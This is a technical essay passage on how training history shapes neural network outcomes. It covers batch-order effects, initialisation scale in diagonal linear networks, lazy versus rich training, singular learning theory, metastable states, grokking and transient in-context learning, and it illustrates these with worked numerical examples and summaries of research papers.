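The formula for the effect of swapping two batches comes from following both orders step by step. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of two batches at the current weights w, and let H_A and H_B be their curvature matrices, which give the change in each gradient for a small movement of the weights. A step on A moves the weights to w − ηg_A. The gradient of B at that point is about g_B − ηH_B g_A, so the two orders give

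A then B: w − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

B then A: w − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), plus terms of order η³ that vanish when both losses are quadratic.

In linear regression with one example per batch, this difference becomes

η²(x_A · x_B)(r_A x_B − r_B x_A),

where r_A and r_B are the errors on the two examples. It is zero if the inputs do not overlap, and it fades as the errors shrink. Suppose x_A = (1, 1, 0) and x_B = (0, 1, 1), both with target 1, and start from zero with a learning rate of 0.1. Training on A and then B gives (0.10, 0.19, 0.09), while B and then A gives (0.09, 0.19, 0.10). If training continues until both examples fit, both runs end at (1/3, 2/3, 1/3).

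The order effect disappears here because it is a combination of the training inputs, and the loss pulls the weights back in those directions. In a nonlinear network, part of the effect can point along the set of solutions, where the loss exerts no pull, so that part remains. Near a hump, as in the two-valley loss, further training can enlarge the effect. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest detecting such disturbances by briefly swapping batches at natural boundaries in a run, such as the start of a new phase.

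### Diagonal linear networks

A slightly more complex model retains information about its starting weights that its initial outputs do not show. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues studied a diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own path to the output, in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020). The network predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, like linear regression, but it computes each coefficient from two trainable weights as βᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ². All the weights start at the same value α, so every coefficient, and therefore the initial output, is zero whatever α is.

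Train this network on the same example, x = (1, 2) with target 5, using infinitely small steps. The endpoint satisfies βᵢ = 2α² sinh(νxᵢ), where ν is the number that makes the prediction equal 5. Solving for ν gives these results:

| Starting weight α | Final coefficients | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.000, 2.000) | 1.000 |
| 1 | (0.925, 2.038) | 0.925 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.422) | 0.155 |
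| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.492) | 0.016 |

All four networks output zero for every input at the start and fit the example at the end. But large starting weights lead to almost the same solution as linear regression, (1, 2), while small ones lead towards (0, 2.5), which ignores the first input.

This happens because each weight grows at a rate proportional to its size. If the prediction falls short of the target by m, log a₁ rises at the rate 2m and log a₂ at the rate 4m. When α is 0.01, a₁ must grow about 12.6-fold by the end of training and a₂ about 158-fold (12.6 squared), so the second input ends up contributing far more to the prediction. When α is 10, a change of half a per cent in the weights is enough to fit the example, and over such a small change proportional growth is almost linear.

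Woodworth and colleagues' first theorem covers any number of inputs and examples. If training reaches zero loss, the final coefficients are those that minimise

Q(β) = α² Σᵢ h(βᵢ/α²), with h(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2),

among all coefficients that fit the data. For large α, Q behaves like the sum of squared coefficients (the L2 penalty), which favours spreading the work over many inputs. For small α it behaves like the sum of their absolute values (the L1 penalty), which favours using few. In the example, (1, 2) has the smaller sum of squares, 5 against 6.25, and (0, 2.5) has the smaller sum of absolute values, 2.5 against 3.

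The choice strongly affects generalisation. If only k of d inputs are relevant, the number of examples needed grows like k log d for a network that starts with small weights, and like d for one that starts with large weights. Woodworth and colleagues also calculated the solution whose weights lie closest to the starting weights, which is the one that training finds in linear regression. It matches the network's true endpoint at both extremes of α but differs in between.

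### When only the accumulated gradients matter

The diagonal network also has conserved quantities. Because aᵢ grows by the same factor as bᵢ shrinks, the product aᵢbᵢ stays at α² throughout training. In the two-input example, 2 log a₁ − log a₂ also stays at log α. One can therefore calculate the starting scale from the final weights, even though it did not affect the initial outputs.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, identified the property that makes such models solvable. Consider the movement of the weights that raises one coefficient as steeply as possible, and the corresponding movement for another coefficient. If carrying out the two movements in either order always leads to the same weights, the parametrisation commutes. For coefficients Gᵢ and Gⱼ, the test is whether

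∇²Gⱼ ∇Gᵢ − ∇²Gᵢ ∇Gⱼ = 0,

which has the same form as the formula for swapping two batches, with coefficients in place of losses. Diagonal networks pass, because each coefficient has its own weights and moving one leaves the others alone.

Li and colleagues prove that when a commuting parametrisation is trained with infinitely small steps, its current weights depend only on the starting weights and the accumulated gradients with respect to the coefficients. The order of the gradients therefore does not matter, even if the loss changes during training, as it does when one batch replaces another.

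The result also makes training equivalent to mirror descent, which applies gradient steps to a transformed copy of the coefficients and then transforms back. In the diagonal network, the transformed copy of βᵢ is arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²). In these coordinates every update is again a sum of training inputs, so the argument from linear regression applies and exactly one reachable point fits all the data. With infinitely small steps, the endpoint of a diagonal network therefore depends on its starting weights but not on the order of its batches.

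Products of matrices generally fail the test. Let two weights, u₁ and u₂, define a matrix with u₁² in its top-left corner and u₁u₂ beside it. An upward push on the corner entry multiplies u₁ and leaves u₂ unchanged, while a push on the entry beside it mixes the two weights. Suppose the weights start at (1, 0), the corner push doubles u₁, and the mixing push turns (u₁, u₂) into (1.25u₁ + 0.75u₂, 0.75u₁ + 1.25u₂). The corner push followed by the mixing push gives (2.5, 1.5), while the opposite order gives (2.5, 0.75), so the same accumulated pushes produce different matrices.

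Li and colleagues prove that training on such a factorised matrix is not, in general, mirror descent of any kind. Nearly all practical networks multiply weight matrices together, so this guarantee of order-independence does not cover them. Order effects in these networks need not last, however, since later training can still remove them.

### Finite steps and noise change the effective start

In the diagonal network, the product aᵢbᵢ is conserved exactly only for infinitely small steps. With learning rate η, one step multiplies aᵢ by 1 + 2ηmxᵢ and bᵢ by 1 − 2ηmxᵢ, so their product shrinks by the factor 1 − 4η²m²xᵢ². Starting at α = 0.1 with η = 0.02, the first step on the usual example multiplies a₁ by 1.2 and a₂ by 1.4. With exact conservation, a₂ would be multiplied by 1.2² = 1.44, so the second input's lead grows slightly less than it would with tiny steps. The run ends at about (0.189,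 2.406) instead of (0.155, 2.422).

Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, turn this observation into a theorem about mini-batch training with finite learning rates. If training converges to a solution, that solution is, apart from a small correction, the one that infinitely small steps would have reached from a different starting point, called the effective initialisation. It equals the original initialisation with each value αᵢ multiplied by a factor that depends on all the gradients computed during training, and therefore on the learning rates and batches.

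These changes do not always help. In a test with 20 examples and 30 inputs, three of them relevant, larger learning rates improved the solutions found by SGD but worsened those found by gradient descent on the full data set. In the two-input calculation, finite steps slightly reduce the lead of the input with the steepest gradient, which is one way the full-data version can do worse.

In an earlier analysis, Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, approximated SGD by a continuous process with random noise and obtained a simpler formula:

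effective αᵢ = αᵢ · exp(−2γcᵢ ∫L dt),

where γ is the learning rate, cᵢ is the average square of input i over the training examples, and the integral adds up the training loss over the whole run. The longer the loss stays high, the smaller the effective start and the fewer inputs the final solution uses. In their experiment, two SGD runs that differed only in which examples they happened to draw accumulated different amounts of loss, and the run with the larger total generalised better.

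To test the formula, Pesme and colleagues trained a network with SGD on 40 examples with 100 inputs each, five of them relevant, and calculated the effective start from the losses along that run. They then ran ordinary gradient descent, with no random batches, from the calculated start. It converged to nearly the same solution as the SGD run. In this model, the noise affects the endpoint only through one number per input, but nobody can calculate those numbers until the run is over.

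Someone who thinks that training samples from a fixed prior could accept the table of starting scales, because the distribution of starting weights is part of the prior. The effect of the learning rate is harder to explain on that view, because changing the learning rate changes the solution that training reaches even when the architecture, the data and the starting weights stay the same.

### Lazy and rich training

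With large starting weights, the diagonal network undergoes lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the network's internal features stay nearly fixed. Small starting weights lead to rich training, in which the features change to suit the data. Larger networks also have these two regimes.

The neural tangent kernel makes the distinction precise. For two inputs x and x′, it is the overlap between the gradients of the network's output at those inputs:

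K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

A small training step on x, with learning rate η and error r, changes the output at x′ by about −ηrK(x, x′), so the kernel K measures how much learning about one input affects the output at another. When the kernel stays constant, training is equivalent to linear regression on fixed features that the starting weights define. Such a network reaches the solution nearest its starting point in the geometry of those features, and if it fits every example, the order of the data doesn't affect that solution.

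In the diagonal network, the kernel is 4Σᵢ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)xᵢxᵢ′. Every input starts with the same weight in this sum. Training on the example x = (1, 2) from α = 10 leaves the two weights almost equal. Training from α = 0.01 gives the second input about 158 times the weight of the first, so whatever the network learns next will rely mainly on the second input.

To see the consequence, suppose the networks that have finished training on (1, 2) and some fresh networks with the same α are all trained on one new example, x = (1, 1) with target 4. This example gives no reason to prefer either input.

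| Starting weight α | Fresh network | Network trained on (1, 2) first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2, 2) | (1.5, 2.5) |
| 0.01 | (2, 2) | (0.025, 3.975) |

Every network fits the new example, so further training on it will not reduce the differences between them. Earlier training affects the lazy network too, but in the rich network it almost completely determines which input the network relies on. The view predicts this effect in real networks, with early features making some later solutions much easier to reach than others.

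The training regime depends on the network's depth and the balance of weights between layers, as well as on starting scale. Woodworth and colleagues show that with two layers, α may have to be exponentially small before training closely follows the L1 rule, while with three or more layers it need not be nearly as small. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) adds that a large imbalance between the weights of the two layers pushes a diagonal network towards lazy training even when its overall scale is small.

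Width also matters, but its effect depends on how engineers scale the network. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) compares two scaling conventions. Under the neural tangent kernel convention, features change less as the network widens, and an infinitely wide network is entirely lazy. Under μP, features change at about the same rate at any width, so a wide network is not necessarily lazy.

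### Features that remove the gradient for their rivals

When the starting weights are very small, the loss often stays flat for long stretches separated by sudden drops. During each flat stretch, the weights are near a saddle, a point where the slope is zero but the loss decreases in at least one direction. At each drop, the network learns a new feature.

A single coefficient s with target σ can produce one step of the staircase. If s is the product of two equal weights, then in suitable units of time it follows ds/dt = 2s(σ − s). Its growth rate is at first roughly proportional to s, so a small s stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly and levels off at σ. From a starting value of 0.0001, a feature with σ = 5 reaches half its final size at time 1.08, and one with σ = 1 at time 4.61. Bordelon and Pehlevan credit Saxe and others with equations of this type for deep linear networks,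 and note that these exact solutions assume uncorrelated inputs with equal variance and matching weights in adjacent layers.

If two features explain separate parts of the target, the network eventually learns both, in an order determined by the data. Learning in stages therefore does not by itself make the outcome depend on history. History matters when features compete to explain the same part of the target. For example, suppose two inputs are always equal, so that either could fit the target alone, and the target is 1. Each coefficient is a single positive weight raised to the power D, the number of layers, and the two weights start at 0.02 and 0.01.

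| Layers D | What training conserves | Final share of each input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | difference of the weights | 50.5% and 49.5% |
| 2 | ratio of the weights | 80% and 20% |
| 3 | difference of their reciprocals | over 99.99% and under 0.01% |

The small head start hardly matters with one layer, but with three it determines which feature dominates, and swapping the two starting values reverses the result. As the leading feature grows, it reduces the error, and once the error is gone the other feature has no gradient to learn from. All the solutions in the table have zero loss and the same sum of absolute values, so neither the loss nor the L1 rule explains which one training reaches here.

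*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) extends this account to two-layer networks with many neurons. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero, and active ones, which contribute to the output. The method then alternates between two stages.

1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction that best matches the remaining error. The strength of that match is the neuron's utility. Dormant neurons have almost no effect on the output, so they do not affect one another.
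2. The first neuron to accumulate enough utility becomes active. All the active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling, which leaves a new and smaller error for the remaining dormant neurons to match.

The neurons interact only through the error, so once one neuron has captured a feature, that feature no longer attracts the others. The utility a neuron needs before it activates, its threshold, depends on its starting size. For common activation functions such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the threshold is the logarithm of one over that size, so a neuron that starts at 0.01 needs 18 per cent more utility than one that starts at 0.02. If neurons square their inputs, the smaller neuron needs about twice as much as the larger one.

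The framework also suggests when to expect runs to differ. If one feature matches the error much better than the others, the network will learn it first from almost any starting weights. In Kunin and colleagues' analysis of networks that learn modular addition, for example, the network learns waves of different frequencies in order of their strength in the data. When two features match the error about equally well, a small difference in starting weights can decide which one the network learns first, and if the features are also interchangeable, it may never learn the other.

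*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the choice between features without referring to the route. It treats training as an attempt to find the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and the corrections it needs. Suppose a crude shortcut takes 20 bits to describe plus 0.2 bits of corrections per example, while a better but more complicated rule takes 100 bits plus 0.1 bits per example. The shortcut gives the shorter total description for fewer than 800 examples, and the complicated rule does for more than 800. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks given more data switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

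If this account holds widely, the amount of data often determines which feature a network learns, and differences in the route matter less. The account is weakest as a rival in two cases. When two features have descriptions of about the same length, as the duplicate inputs do, compression favours neither. Description length also does not obviously explain why networks that finish training on identical data would differ because of what they learned beforehand, as the two diagonal networks do.

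### From small models to real networks

The exact results are proven, but under strict assumptions. Woodworth and colleagues' formula and the commuting results assume infinitely small steps, and the formula also assumes that training reaches zero loss. Pesme and colleagues prove that their noisy process reaches zero loss with high probability, but only for small learning rates and a particular model of the noise. For the diagonal network, Even and colleagues drop both restrictions. They also point out that theorists did not yet fully understand the implicit bias of ReLU networks or of products of matrices, even with infinitely small steps. Kunin and colleagues prove that their two-stage method matches gradient descent in diagonal networks as the starting weights approach zero. For other architectures, the two agree closely in experiments, but there is still no general proof.

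Experiments by Woodworth and colleagues suggest that a broadly similar change of regime occurs in matrix completion, where a model fills in the missing entries of a table, and in deep ReLU networks. The usual starting scales for those networks lay close to the boundary between lazy and rich training. Real networks may therefore depend strongly on their starting features even as those features keep changing, and theories of the two extremes don't describe that mixture well.

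For classification, the theory also predicts that the starting weights stop mattering if training continues long enough. The standard loss for classifiers never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing and the starting weights become negligible by comparison. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) shows that a diagonal network trained for infinitely long ends with the rich bias however large its starting weights were. Real runs stop long before that limit, so a finished classifier may still reflect its starting weights.

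Noise may remove some of the starting weights' influence sooner. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that random batches and finite steps can erase or rearrange structure set by the starting weights, while smoother training may preserve it. The shrinking products in the diagonal network are a simple example, although there the noise replaces dependence on the starting weights with dependence on what happens during the run.

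Deliberately chosen starting weights can have a large effect in practical networks. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) reviews work on meta-learning, in which researchers optimise a network's starting weights so that it can learn new tasks from very few examples. This greatly changes the network's inductive biases without changing its architecture. The reviewed studies leave open whether well-chosen starting weights could entirely override the architecture's influence.

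Ordinary random starts differ from one another much less than that. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's deep linear networks, the part of the test error that comes from the random draw of the starting weights has a factor of one over the width, because differences between individual neurons tend to average out in a wide layer. A wide network of this kind could reach nearly the same result for every seed but a different one if its designers chose unusual starting weights or trained it on another task first.

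## The view that history matters only at certain stages

Many training runs alternate between long stretches in which little changes and short periods in which the network reorganises. On the third view, history matters mainly during the short periods, because disturbances during the long stretches usually fade. Later structures can also replace earlier ones, in which case what the network learned early affects the result only if some of it survives.

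Sensitivity can concentrate in this way because each training step multiplies the effect of earlier nudges to the weights. In the two-valley loss, each step multiplied a small nudge by about 1.2 near the hump and 0.6 near the bottom of a valley. Suppose a run spends 20 steps near the bottom of a single valley, which then splits in two as other weights change, and another 20 steps near the new hump. A nudge at the beginning shrinks to 0.6²⁰ × 1.2²⁰, or about 0.0014, of its original size. A nudge at the split grows about 38-fold, so its effect is some 27,000 times as large. Along a flat line of solutions, however, the factor is 1, so steps there do not shrink a nudge along the line.

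Researchers test this kind of sensitivity by disturbing real networks at different times during training. The view also needs an explanation of why learning happens in stages, and one candidate comes from Bayesian statistics.

### Loss against complexity

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings compute the same function, as in neural networks. It measures a solution's complexity by how quickly V(ε), the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's own, shrinks as ε shrinks. For small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

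With one weight and the loss w², the loss is within ε of its minimum when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The width of this range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With the flatter loss w⁴, λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ, and a bowl-shaped quadratic loss in d weights has λ = d/2. The coefficient is therefore a kind of effective count of weights. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that many changes to its weights hardly affect the loss.

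After n examples, the Bayesian posterior gives each weight setting a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−n × loss). That factor drops sharply once a setting's loss exceeds the solution's loss L by more than about 1/n. The total probability around the solution is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × V(1/n), or e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy,

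F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The solution with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) gives the full formula, which has further terms that grow more slowly with n.

In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, the volumes were those of functions that fitted every training example. Here, the comparison also includes imperfect solutions, and the favoured solution depends on the amount of data. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 5, and a complex one has L = 0.09 and λ = 50.

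| Examples | F, simple solution | F, complex solution | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 1,360.5 | overwhelmingly for simple |
| 47,000 | 4,753.8 | 4,767.9 | over a million to one for simple |
| 50,000 | 5,054.1 | 5,041.0 | about half a million to one for complex |
| 100,000 | 10,057.6 | 9,575.6 | overwhelmingly for complex |

The posterior begins to favor the complex solution near n = 48,600, where that solution's advantage in loss, 0.01n, overtakes its complexity penalty, 45 log n. Although the two free energies change smoothly, the odds reverse almost completely between 47,000 and 50,000 examples. A learner that followed the posterior would therefore change little for a long time and then change abruptly.

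Such a learner passes through stages, but the earlier stages do not affect the later ones. Its free energies depend on the data and the solutions, not on the order in which the examples arrived. After 50,000 examples, the complex solution has the lower free energy, regardless of which solution had the lower free energy after 10,000. The theory describes an equilibrium, so history can matter only when training fails to reach it.

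### Stuck in a solution that is no longer preferred

A network can be in a state similar to what physicists call a metastable state, which is stable against small disturbances although a better state exists. For example, water can stay liquid below its freezing point if nothing triggers ice to form.

Take a three-layer network with the same weight u in each layer, so that the strength of its only feature is u³. The target strength is 1, and training adds a penalty of strength c on large weights:

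L(u) = ½(1 − u³)² + cu².

At c = 0.3, this loss has one valley at u = 0.92, where the network has learned most of the feature and the loss is 0.28, and another at u = 0, where it has learned none of it and the loss is 0.50. The hump between them, at u = 0.20, is only 0.004 higher than the valley at u = 0.

Raising the penalty to 0.8 in a network that has learned the feature removes the valley at 0.92, and the weight falls to zero. Restoring the penalty to 0.3 brings back the better valley, but zero is still a valley too, so gradient descent leaves the network there. The network has lost the feature even though the data and settings are the same as at the start, an effect called hysteresis.

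The noise of SGD can carry a network over such a hump. If it acts like heat in a physical system, the average waiting time follows the Arrhenius law,

τ = τ₀ exp(ΔE/T),

where ΔE is the height of the barrier and the effective temperature T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If a barrier multiplies the waiting time by 100, halving the learning rate raises that factor to 10,000. A barrier that delays one run slightly can trap another for longer than anyone would train it.

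Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on a three-layer linear network with 170 weights and two features to learn. From random starting weights, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs. They then reduced the penalty and started the network from a checkpoint that had learned only one feature under the stronger penalty. It took about 5,500 epochs to learn the second. A network that started with neither feature needed more than 10,000. When they varied the learning rate, the logarithm of the waiting time rose almost exactly linearly with batch size divided by learning rate, as the law predicts.

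The barrier they inferred from the waiting times was 0.15, about 50 times the height of the lowest pass between the two states. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which a noisy network can move, which make the lowest pass hard to find.

Every trapped network that Ersoy and Wiesner describe eventually escaped, so enough training removed the bad start's effect on the features learned. If training had stopped after 5,000 epochs, the effect would have seemed permanent. But Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately placed these networks in the traps, and the network with ordinary random weights avoided them. Their experiment shows how a metastable state affects a run, but not how often normal training enters one.

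### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues looked for stages in the training of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention heads move information from one position to another. One of their two models, with two layers and about three million weights, learned to predict the next token in ordinary text.

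They estimated λ at checkpoints throughout the run. From each checkpoint, they ran a noisy version of SGD that kept the weights nearby, and measured how much the loss rose on average. A small rise indicates a low λ. They marked a stage boundary wherever the curve of λ levelled off, then separately examined what the network had learned in each stage.

| Steps | What changed in the language model |
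|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common phrases and began to use the positions of tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token developed in the first layer |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads developed in the second layer |

The last two changes build a single circuit that continues repeated patterns. If the text has contained "Ada Lovelace" and the current token is "Ada", the circuit predicts "Lovelace". A first-layer head adds a record of the preceding token to each token. The induction head then searches for a token whose record matches the current token, and copies that token to the output. This circuit lets the network use information from earlier in the text even if that information did not appear in training.

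Hoogland and colleagues repeated the run with five seeds, and all four stages appeared every time. The runs varied more after the fourth stage, and in three of them the last part of training divided into further stages. Their other model, which learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input, went through the same five stages with every seed. Researchers studying induction heads in other transformers found that the heads form suddenly, at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes.

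The regular arrival of induction heads is good evidence that whether a network gains this ability does not depend strongly on the seed. It is weaker evidence about where in the network the circuit forms, because the heads in a layer all have the same structure and only their random starting weights can determine which of them becomes an induction head. A regular order of stages also does not show that runs develop the same way at the transitions, since five runs could reach every stage on time and still diverge there in ways that do not affect λ.

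The boundaries between stages are also less sharp than they appear in the table. The heads of the future induction circuit began to work together during the second stage, before this had any measurable effect on the output. λ fell during the third stage, although the simple trade-off between loss and complexity predicts a rise at each transition. Hoogland and colleagues regard fully explaining such falls as an open problem. They also point out that λ and the network changed at the same time, which does not establish that the changes in λ caused the changes in the network.

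### How closely SGD follows the Bayesian account

A Bayesian learner uses all n examples at once, while SGD updates a single set of weights one batch at a time. Applying the free-energy formula to training means substituting the length of the run for n, which Hoogland and colleagues call an analogy. They cite 2023 work by Chen and others on small autoencoders, which compress their input and reconstruct it. In those networks, both Bayesian inference and SGD switched abruptly between ways of encoding the data, and the estimates of λ changed at the same time.

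Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) examined the analogy in a setting where they could adjust the trade-off (*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*). Each sequence contained 16 input-output pairs. Each output was a weighted sum of the eight numbers in its input, plus noise. The weights, which they call the task, stayed the same within a sequence and came from a fixed list of M tasks.

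A transformer can predict the outputs in two ways. It can use ridge regression, which estimates the task from the pairs seen so far and works for tasks not on the list. It can also memorise the list and combine its tasks according to how well each fits those pairs. For any finite list, memorising gives the lower loss. As the list grows, this advantage shrinks and the memorised solution should become more complex, so the switch to memorising should come later. In the worked example, halving the difference in loss and doubling the difference in λ would move the switch from about 48,600 examples to about 222,000.

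The transformers, which had 2.65 million weights, largely behaved this way. With very short lists, they memorised the tasks without first approaching ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, they approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their performance on unlisted tasks improved and later deteriorated. The estimated λ of the memorising networks rose with the length of the list, and it passed that of ridge regression at about the length where the networks began to approach ridge regression first. Above 32 tasks it stopped rising, possibly because the networks had not fully memorised the list.

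The analogy fails for longer lists. With 362 or more tasks, the networks settled on ridge regression and never left it, although the Bayesian account implies that memorising must eventually win for every finite list. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: too little capacity, too little training, a declining ability to learn new things, or a real difference between SGD and Bayesian inference. If the networks had too little capacity, no training history would have led to the memorised solution, but if earlier training had reduced their ability to learn, the outcome would depend on history in a way that the equilibrium theory cannot describe.

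### Grokking

The ridge networks switched from a general method to a memorised one, and in grokking the reverse happens. A network trained on some of the possible sums in modular arithmetic soon gets nearly all of those right, but does no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the rest rises abruptly to almost 100 per cent.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) explains the switch from memorising to generalising by comparing the complexity of the two solutions. Memorising becomes more complex with every added example, while a general algorithm for modular addition has the same complexity however many examples there are. The general algorithm is therefore simpler when there is enough data, but it is harder to reach, so the network memorises first. As the general algorithm takes over, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the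 weights, removes those that stored the individual answers.

The free-energy formula does not predict this delay. Both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so the one with the lower λ has the lower free energy, and a learner in equilibrium would switch to the general algorithm as soon as the data made it the simpler of the two. In grokking, the training set never changes. The memorised solution lasts because training reached it first, and researchers disagree about what keeps the network there.

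Ersoy and Wiesner propose a barrier as an explanation for grokking. They produced a grokking-like curve by giving a trapped network only 25 training examples. Its test error stayed well above its training error for about 1,500 epochs, then dropped sharply as the network learned the second feature. But their linear network cannot memorise noisy examples, so its training error never approached zero, whereas in ordinary grokking it does. They take this as a sign that grokking may not require memorisation, and add that the name may cover several phenomena.

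Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for such a barrier in a one-layer transformer and found none. The network learned arithmetic modulo 67 from half of all pairs of numbers. Using a version of the Wang-Landau method for continuous weights, they estimated the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. For the two tasks on which the network grokked, x + y and x² + y, they found no low-volume region between memorising and generalising. At low training loss, networks that generalised occupied far more of the weight space than networks that memorised. They conclude that the memorising state is not metastable.

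Zhang and colleagues compare a network that has memorised its training data to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves into a crystal. The molecules can still rearrange afterwards, but extremely slowly. Similarly, training lowers the loss so quickly that the network ends up among the memorising solutions, where the gradients are too small to move it quickly. When the researchers held the overall size of the weights at a suitable value, the delay before the network generalised almost vanished. An experimental optimiser that steers training towards regions of large volume also removed most of the delay, without any limit on the weights. On a third task, x³ + xy² + y, neither ordinarily trained networks nor typical low-loss networks generalised, so large volume does not guarantee a general solution.

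A barrier could still exist even though their map shows none, because the map reduces hundreds of thousands of weights to two numbers and would not show barriers between networks with the same loss and accuracy. The two studies also used very different networks, so each explanation could be right in its own setting. In August 2026, *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) noted that nobody had yet proposed a unified explanation.

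Both accounts treat the memorised solution as temporary, but which one is right affects how long early training keeps its influence. If a barrier protects the memorised solution, its lifetime depends exponentially on the learning rate and batch size, and a modest change to either could make the solution outlast any practical training run. If training is merely slow, the network is already drifting towards the general solution, and methods that speed up the drift should work reliably.

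### Abilities that appear and fade

In-context learning is a network's ability to learn a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that this ability can emerge and then disappear as training continues.

The researchers trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with labels, followed by a ninth character for the network to label. Three of the eight always belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each class also kept its label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead. To see which strategy the network used, the researchers tested it on sequences with new labels, 0 and 1, assigned at random. Memorised labels don't help on these sequences, and guessing between 0 and 1 is right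 half the time.

Accuracy on this test rose and then fell back, while the loss on the training task kept falling. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, before the ability peaked. The rise and fall occurred with both seeds and at every depth tested, though more classes slowed the decline and an L2 penalty on the weights seemed to prevent it.

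This is a real case of the late replacement that Hebbar and Hubinger sketched. Someone who tested the network at its peak could not have foreseen the replacement from the falling training loss.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the internals of a smaller version of the network, which had two layers and saw two labelled characters before the final one. The strategy that took over was a hybrid. The network had memorised which label belongs to which character, but it could use this knowledge only when the correct label appeared somewhere in the input. When the experimenters swapped the two labels, the network followed the swapped labels in the early phase but gave the label from training in the late phase.

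The early strategy used an induction circuit, in which first-layer heads attended to the previous token and second-layer heads copied a label to the output. In the later strategy, the second-layer heads still copied a label, but the first-layer heads attended to their own position instead. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining parts from different checkpoints of the same run. When they gave earlier checkpoints the final second layer, the networks' behaviour barely changed, except at the very beginning of training. When they fixed the first layer at an intermediate checkpoint, the behaviour stopped changing from that point on.

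### When replacement erases history

Replacement removes differences between runs if every run ends with the same successor, but a successor built from earlier parts could carry differences forward. An experiment by Singh and colleagues provides a partial test. They also trained a two-layer network on data that only the hybrid strategy can solve, then continued training from checkpoints of that run on the standard data, which either strategy can solve.

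Networks from early checkpoints developed in-context learning and then lost it, while those from later checkpoints never developed it. All of them ended with the hybrid strategy. The experiment resembles common continuation. The networks' different histories determined whether in-context learning ever appeared, but had no effect on which strategy dominated at the end.

A trace may still remain inside the network. Data that only in-context learning can solve is hard for a fresh network to learn, but Singh and colleagues found that the network learned it quickly if they supplied the finished second layer from a standard run and kept it fixed. Second layers from the hybrid-only run helped in the same way only if they were taken between about 10 and 32 million training sequences into that run.

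So two networks with the same dominant strategy can differ in what they can easily learn next. The comparison does not prove that the in-context phase caused this difference, because the two runs also trained on different data until the end. A stricter test would train both networks on the same data for a long time and then compare their second layers.

Singh and colleagues' mathematical model suggests when a successor will take over at all. With single numbers in place of their vectors, its loss is

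((1 − abc)² + μ) × (1 − dbc)² + α(ad)².

Here a is the first-layer part that in-context learning needs, d is the part that its successor needs, and both strategies share the second-layer parts b and c. The last term makes a and d compete. In the full model, d is a longer vector than a and takes longer to learn, so in-context learning appears first. The constant μ puts in-context learning at a disadvantage. If μ is above zero, only the successor can bring the loss to zero, and it eventually replaces in-context learning. If μ is zero, either strategy can do so, and the network keeps the faster one because no gradient remains once the loss reaches zero. It would likewise keep the slower strategy if it began with that one fully in place.

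To remove the handicap in a real transformer, Singh and colleagues made one of the example characters identical to the character to be classified, rather than just a member of the same class. In-context learning then persisted. In this model, a later solution that fits the data better replaces the earlier one and erases the history, but if the two fit equally well, the earlier one remains. Likewise, when two features can explain the same part of the target, the one learned first remains.

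Even if a later solution always replaces an earlier one, the replacement takes time. In the larger transformers that Singh and colleagues trained, in-context learning declined so slowly that some of it remained when training ended. A developer who stops at that point gets a network that still has the ability, though enough further training might remove it.

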